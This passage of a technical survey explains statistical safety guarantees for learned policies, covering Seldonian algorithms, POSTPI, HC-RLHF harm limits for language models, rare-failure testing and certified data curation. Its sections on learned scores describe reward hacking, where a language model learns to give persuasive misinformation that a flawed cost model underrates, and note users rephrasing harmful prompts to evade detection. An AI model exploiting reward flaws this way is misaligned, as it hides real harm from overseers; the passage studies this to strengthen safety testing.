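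A larger penalty for wrecking the robot would make this policy fail, but someone has to anticipate the danger and decide how large the penalty should be. The learner also has to recognize the dangerous action before trying it. If neither the log nor the user's knowledge of the environment shows which actions are dangerous, the learner can find out only by taking one.

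## 2019 to 2026: certifying learned rewards, harm limits and rare events

Most of the guarantees so far protect only the return, and for many systems nobody can write a reward that covers everything that matters. Since 2019, researchers have applied the deployment test to other quantities, such as dangerously low blood sugar or the harm in a chatbot's answers, and to rewards learned from human judgements.

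### A limit on any measurable behaviour

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define a function g that measures undesirable behaviour. A value above zero is unacceptable. An algorithm a that learns from data D must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that meet this condition Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*.

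For a policy, g can be the expected harm under the new policy minus the expected harm under the baseline. If the user counts lost return as the harm, this is the same as the 2015 test. The user can also choose a measure of harm that conflicts with the return, or set several constraints at once. A shop could require that a new policy neither lower its sales nor increase complaints. With an error level of 2.5% for each constraint, the chance that the algorithm outputs a policy that breaks at least one of them is at most 5%.

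For policies, the user needs only a rule for scoring a logged episode, such as 1 if the customer complained and 0 otherwise. The user doesn't need to know how much harm any particular policy does.

The usual alternative is to subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but choosing the size of the penalty can take expert knowledge or further data analysis. Even with a well-chosen penalty, an algorithm with little data can return a harmful policy by mistake.

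Like the 2015 method, the Seldonian algorithms split the data, search for a candidate and test it. If the test relies on a reasonable but false assumption, such as that the average is normally distributed, Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

### Grades and insulin

In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to overestimate men's grades and underestimate women's. Two versions of the new algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 of each other, with approximately 95% confidence.

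Another experiment tested classifiers that predicted whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers reliably met all five, without a significant loss of accuracy. Two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one definition.

The third application was a formula for how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. Each episode was one day in a detailed simulator of human metabolism, and the constraint was that low blood sugar must not become more common than under the initial formula. A standard algorithm, included for comparison, used importance weighting to pick the policy with the highest estimated return. Its reward penalized low blood sugar, but it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian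 algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the policy with one to five months of data.

Zero failures in 200 trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Thomas and colleagues did not intend either algorithm for direct clinical use, and they state that their framework does not address undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

### Improving a reward that nobody can observe

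When nobody can write a formula for the reward, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can learn a reward function from people's comparisons of episodes and then train a policy to maximize it.

A policy can improve the learned reward and still be worse under the true one. Suppose raters compare videos of a delivery robot, and their choices leave it unclear how much they mind a scratched parcel. A new policy saves 2 minutes per delivery but adds 0.5 scratches on average.

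| How bad a scratch is | Gain of the new policy |
|---|---|
| As bad as 1 minute of delay | +1.5 minutes |
| As bad as 3 minutes (best fit to the comparisons) | +0.5 minutes |
| As bad as 10 minutes | −3 minutes |

A learner that uses only the best-fitting reward deploys the new policy. Brown and Niekum argue in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* that such single estimates rule out a rigorous safety analysis. One remedy would be to require a gain under every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well, much as Petrik and colleagues require a gain in every plausible model of the environment. The robot would then keep its old policy until further comparisons had ruled out the reward function in the third row.

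In *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback*, Tse, Thomas and Niekum (2025) present POSTPI (Policy Optimization and Safety Test for Policy Improvement), an algorithm that needs only a set of comparisons, an initial policy and an error level δ. It guarantees that the probability of returning a policy worse than the initial one under the true reward is at most δ, even though nobody observes that reward. The researchers report that POSTPI reliably met this guarantee in Safety Gymnasium, a suite of simulated control tasks. They describe the probability that conventional RLHF returns a poor policy as unacceptably high.

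Any guarantee of this kind depends on how the raters' choices relate to the true reward. If scratches are invisible in the videos, raters make the same choices whether or not scratches matter, so no algorithm can determine from the comparisons alone whether they do. The "true reward" is then the one that explains the raters' choices, and the company still has to judge whether that is the reward it cares about.

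### A harm limit for language models

POSTPI protects performance relative to an initial policy. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, instead set an absolute limit on harm. Their method, HC-RLHF, builds on Safe RLHF, which uses separate sets of human comparisons to train a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. Safe RLHF then trains a language model to be helpful while keeping its average cost below a limit, but doesn't guarantee that the final model meets that limit.

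HC-RLHF works as follows:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. It trains the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. During training, the average cost plus K standard deviations must stay below the limit.
3. The trained model answers the test prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. A t-test gives an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

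Training repeatedly checks the cost on the same data, so a model can look less harmful there than it is. The margin K allows for this:

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n,

where B is the number of answers in a training batch and n is the number of test prompts. The multipliers t and t′ come from the t-test and are both about 1.3 for δ = 0.1. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because they gave a good balance in practice.

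The training constraint can be much stricter than the test. Suppose B is 64, n is 4,000 and the costs have a standard deviation of 5. The average cost must stay about 3.4 below the limit during training, but only 0.1 below it to pass the test. A model that satisfies the training constraint is therefore very likely to pass, but it gives up some helpfulness.

The proof uses a t-test, which assumes that the average is normally distributed, but Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test if costs have a known range. The published algorithm always compares the bound with zero, so the proof covers a limit below zero only if the program first subtracts that limit from every score.

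The prompts must also come from the same distribution during testing and deployment. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection. A user who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail also violates this assumption.

If HC-RLHF finds no solution, a company may go back to its earlier model. This outcome counts as safe in the proof, but nobody has tested the earlier model against the harm limit. A new model can also meet the limit and still be more harmful than the earlier one. To rule that out, the company would have to test the difference in harm between the two models.

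### Thirty trials without a failure

Chittepu and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For one of them, Llama3.2-3B, they used GPT-4 to compare answers from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated the same model's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. If the two models were equally harmful, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 46 to 29 about 6% of the time, so the evidence for lower harm is weaker than that for greater helpfulness.

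They also repeated the procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with resampled training sets of 1,000 prompts and δ = 0.1. It never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large held-out dataset. The resampled training sets overlap, so the trials are not fully independent. If they were, 30 trials without a failure would rule out failure rates above 9.5% at 95% confidence, just enough to support the claimed 10%.

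Every candidate passed the test in those 30 trials. The experiment is therefore evidence that the strict training limit worked, but it provides little evidence about whether the test would catch a harmful model.

Another experiment used five limits from 0 down to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

### How errors in the learned scores pass through the test

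In all these runs, the same cost model that guided training also decided what counted as a failure. The test certifies the average learned cost, which differs from the average real harm by the cost model's average error:

average real harm = average learned cost + average error.

Suppose the learned cost averages −1 on 4,000 test prompts, with a standard deviation of 5. The upper bound is −0.9, so the model passes with a limit of zero. But if the cost model scores persuasive medical misinformation 10 points too low, and 15% of the answers contain it, the average real harm is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is above the limit. More test prompts would narrow the bound around −1 but would not reduce the 1.5-point error.

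Training the language model can also increase the cost model's average error. Suppose only 0.2% of the answers in the cost model's training data contained such misinformation. The average error on that data would be 0.02, so the cost model would have looked accurate. If raters find these answers helpful, the reward model scores them highly, and the cost model does not flag them as harmful. If the language model then learns to give such answers 20% of the time, the average error rises to 2.

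*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes this sequence for RLHF in general: the learned reward usually has a low expected error on its training data before a policy begins to optimize it. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning From Trajectory Preference Feedback*, warn that reliance on learned rewards leaves RLHF open to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward. HC-RLHF limits how far the model may move from its starting point, which restrains reward hacking but does not quantify the remaining error.

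HC-RLHF's training also doesn't determine where zero falls on the cost scale. The cost model is trained only on comparisons, and adding 5 to every score would leave all the predicted comparisons unchanged. But a language model with an average cost of −1 would then have an average of 4 and fail a limit of zero, even though its answers were the same. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits these terms. Someone must therefore examine answers near the limit to find out what level of harm the limit represents.

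For the final test, a company could have people, rather than the cost model, judge a fresh sample of the trained model's answers. The bound would then apply to the share of answers that the raters consider harmful. This costs more, and raters also miss some harmful answers, but any errors in the cost model that training may have exploited would not affect the result.

### Showing that an event is rare

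Human judgements still have to be numerous if the harm is rare. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A test at error level δ can rule out every failure rate for which this chance is below δ, so a limit of p requires about

n = ln(1/δ)/p

trials without a failure. For δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. A single failure raises the requirement by more than half.

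| Limit on the failure rate | Trials if none fail | Trials if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Hoeffding's inequality would need far more trials here, about 150 million to shrink its margin to 1 in 10,000, because it allows for outcomes as variable as a coin flip.

A policy that only just meets the limit will almost never pass. With 30,000 trials and no failures allowed, a policy whose true failure rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a policy needs a true failure rate of about 1 in 580,000. Allowing a few failures can make good policies more likely to pass, but the test then needs more trials.

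If people judged 4,000 answers, the number in HC-RLHF's test set in its larger experiment, and found none harmful, this would rule out only harm rates above about 1 in 1,300. A limit that sounds strict in a test can permit a lot of harm in use. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a day would fail 100 times a day.

The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 100 prompts and makes 300 small variations of each, the 30,000 results may contain little more information than 100. Comparing the new policy with a baseline that also fails occasionally takes more data than checking it against a fixed limit. If both policies fail once in 10,000 episodes, a test to show that the new policy's failure rate is higher by no more than 1 in 10,000 needs about 220,000 episodes of each policy to have a 95% chance of passing.

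A log from the baseline can replace some of these trials if the new policy is similar enough. Let w be the largest possible importance weight, so that the new policy is at most w times as likely as the baseline to produce any given episode. The new policy then fails at most w times as often. If the log contains n episodes and no failures, the new policy's failure rate is below 3w/n with 95% confidence.

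In the earlier two-action example with 20 decisions per episode, the largest weight was 127,000, so certifying a limit of 1 in 10,000 from the log would require 3.8 billion episodes. Mixing the new policy with the baseline at λ = 0.25 lowers the largest weight to 38, so about 1.1 million episodes are enough. If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never takes, the weight w has no upper bound.

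### A better average with a worse tail

A test on average return can approve a policy that makes disasters more common. Suppose a customer-service assistant earns 1 for each query it resolves, 0 for each it does not, and −100 each time it reveals another customer's private data. The old policy resolves 70% of queries and leaks data in one conversation per million. The new one resolves 75% and leaks data in one conversation per 10,000.

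| Measure | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Return that 99% of conversations equal or exceed | 0 | 0 |
| Average return over the worst 1% of conversations | −0.01 | −1.00 |
| Leaks per million conversations | 1 | 100 |

The average improves even though leaks become 100 times as common, so the change would correctly pass a valid test on the average. If the penalty for a leak exceeds the value of about 500 resolved queries, the new policy has the lower average.

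An approximate test can then fail badly. If a leak counts as −1,000, the new policy's true average is 0.65, below the old policy's 0.70. But 82% of samples of 2,000 conversations contain no leak. In almost all of those samples, the average is close to 0.75, the variance looks small and the new policy passes a t-test. Using a test with a nominal error level of 5% would therefore result in deploying a worse policy about 82% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality would still hold, but with returns from −1,000 to 1 its margin would be about 1,000 times as wide as for returns between 0 and 1.

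To guard against rare disasters, the user has to choose a measure that reflects them. The percentile in the second row of the table can miss leaks entirely because they are rarer than 1%. The measure in the third row, often called the conditional value at risk, does reflect them. In this example, certifying that it is at least −0.5 means showing that leaks occur in fewer than 1 in 20,000 conversations, which takes about 60,000 conversations without a leak. The Seldonian framework can also limit the leak rate directly by scoring each conversation as 1 if it contains a leak and 0 otherwise.

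HC-RLHF certifies only the average cost, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. For example, if 1% of answers have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is −0.79, which is within a limit of zero.

### Certifying the training data

Checking each new policy for rare harm requires many trials with that policy. In *Certified Safety Curation* (September 2026), Haroon and Fleming proposed certifying the data from which a policy learns instead. An offline learner that copies the behaviour in its log will also copy dangerous behaviour, so they try to select episodes that are mostly safe. An episode counts as unsafe if its total cost, such as time spent in hazardous areas, exceeds a fixed limit.

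Their method uses only two kinds of judgement. Labellers compare pairs of short clips and say which is safer, and they say of 200 randomly chosen episodes whether each exceeded the limit. The method then works as follows:

1. It trains a neural network on the comparisons to score how safe each state is, and gives every episode the average score of its states.
2. It starts with the 15% of episodes that have the highest scores. Using the labelled episodes among them, it tests whether at most 25% of this selection is unsafe, at an error level of 10%.
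3. If the selection passes, it tests a slightly larger one, and so on up to 70% of the log. It stops at the first failure and certifies the last selection that passed.
4. It trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes. If even the first selection fails, it uses a cautious selection and reports that it has no certificate.

About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes will fall in the first selection, and at most about four of those may be unsafe. The method can use the full 10% at every step without dividing it among the tests. This works because it can certify a bad selection only if it passes the first bad one it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

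Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated tasks with robots that run or navigate around hazards. The resulting policies kept their average cost within the limit on 12 tasks, compared with two for policies that imitated the whole log. Imitating only the episodes known to be safe also succeeded on 12, but it requires a label for every episode. The method issued a certificate on only four tasks. When they allowed up to 40% unsafe episodes, it certified selections on eight of the nine tasks they analyzed in more detail.

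This caution reduced reward on some tasks. On one navigation task, the certified policy had an average cost of 8.7 and a reward of 7.2, while a policy that imitated the whole log had an average cost of 36.9 and a reward of 17.5.

When they repeated the labelling 2,000 times for each setting, the method certified a bad selection in at most 7.8% of draws. But as with the 2015 test, a low rate across all draws does not limit the share of certificates that are wrong. On the Ant task, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of draws, and every one was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting each certificate with an estimate of how often the method would issue one.

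A policy trained on mostly safe episodes can still be unsafe, because small errors in imitation can lead the robot into situations that the selected episodes do not cover. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59, almost three times the limit of 20. Other learners can do worse than imitation on the same data. A method that aims for high returns stayed within the limit in all 36 runs on selections from the four tasks certified at 25%. With the looser 40% certificate, it broke the limit on at least one selection from every navigation task.

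Haroon and Fleming also tested the finished policies directly. With the 15 tasks pooled, the upper bound on the chance that an episode exceeds its limit was 22.4%, compared with 62.7% for imitating the whole log. A policy that stays within the limit on average may therefore still exceed it in a fair number of episodes.

The judgements in these experiments came from the simulators' own cost functions. Haroon and Fleming found no false certificates when they added random errors to these judgements, but they did not use human labellers, whose mistakes may be systematic. If labellers consistently overlook one kind of danger, the certificate will count those episodes as safe, just as HC-RLHF's test relies on its cost model even when that model is wrong.
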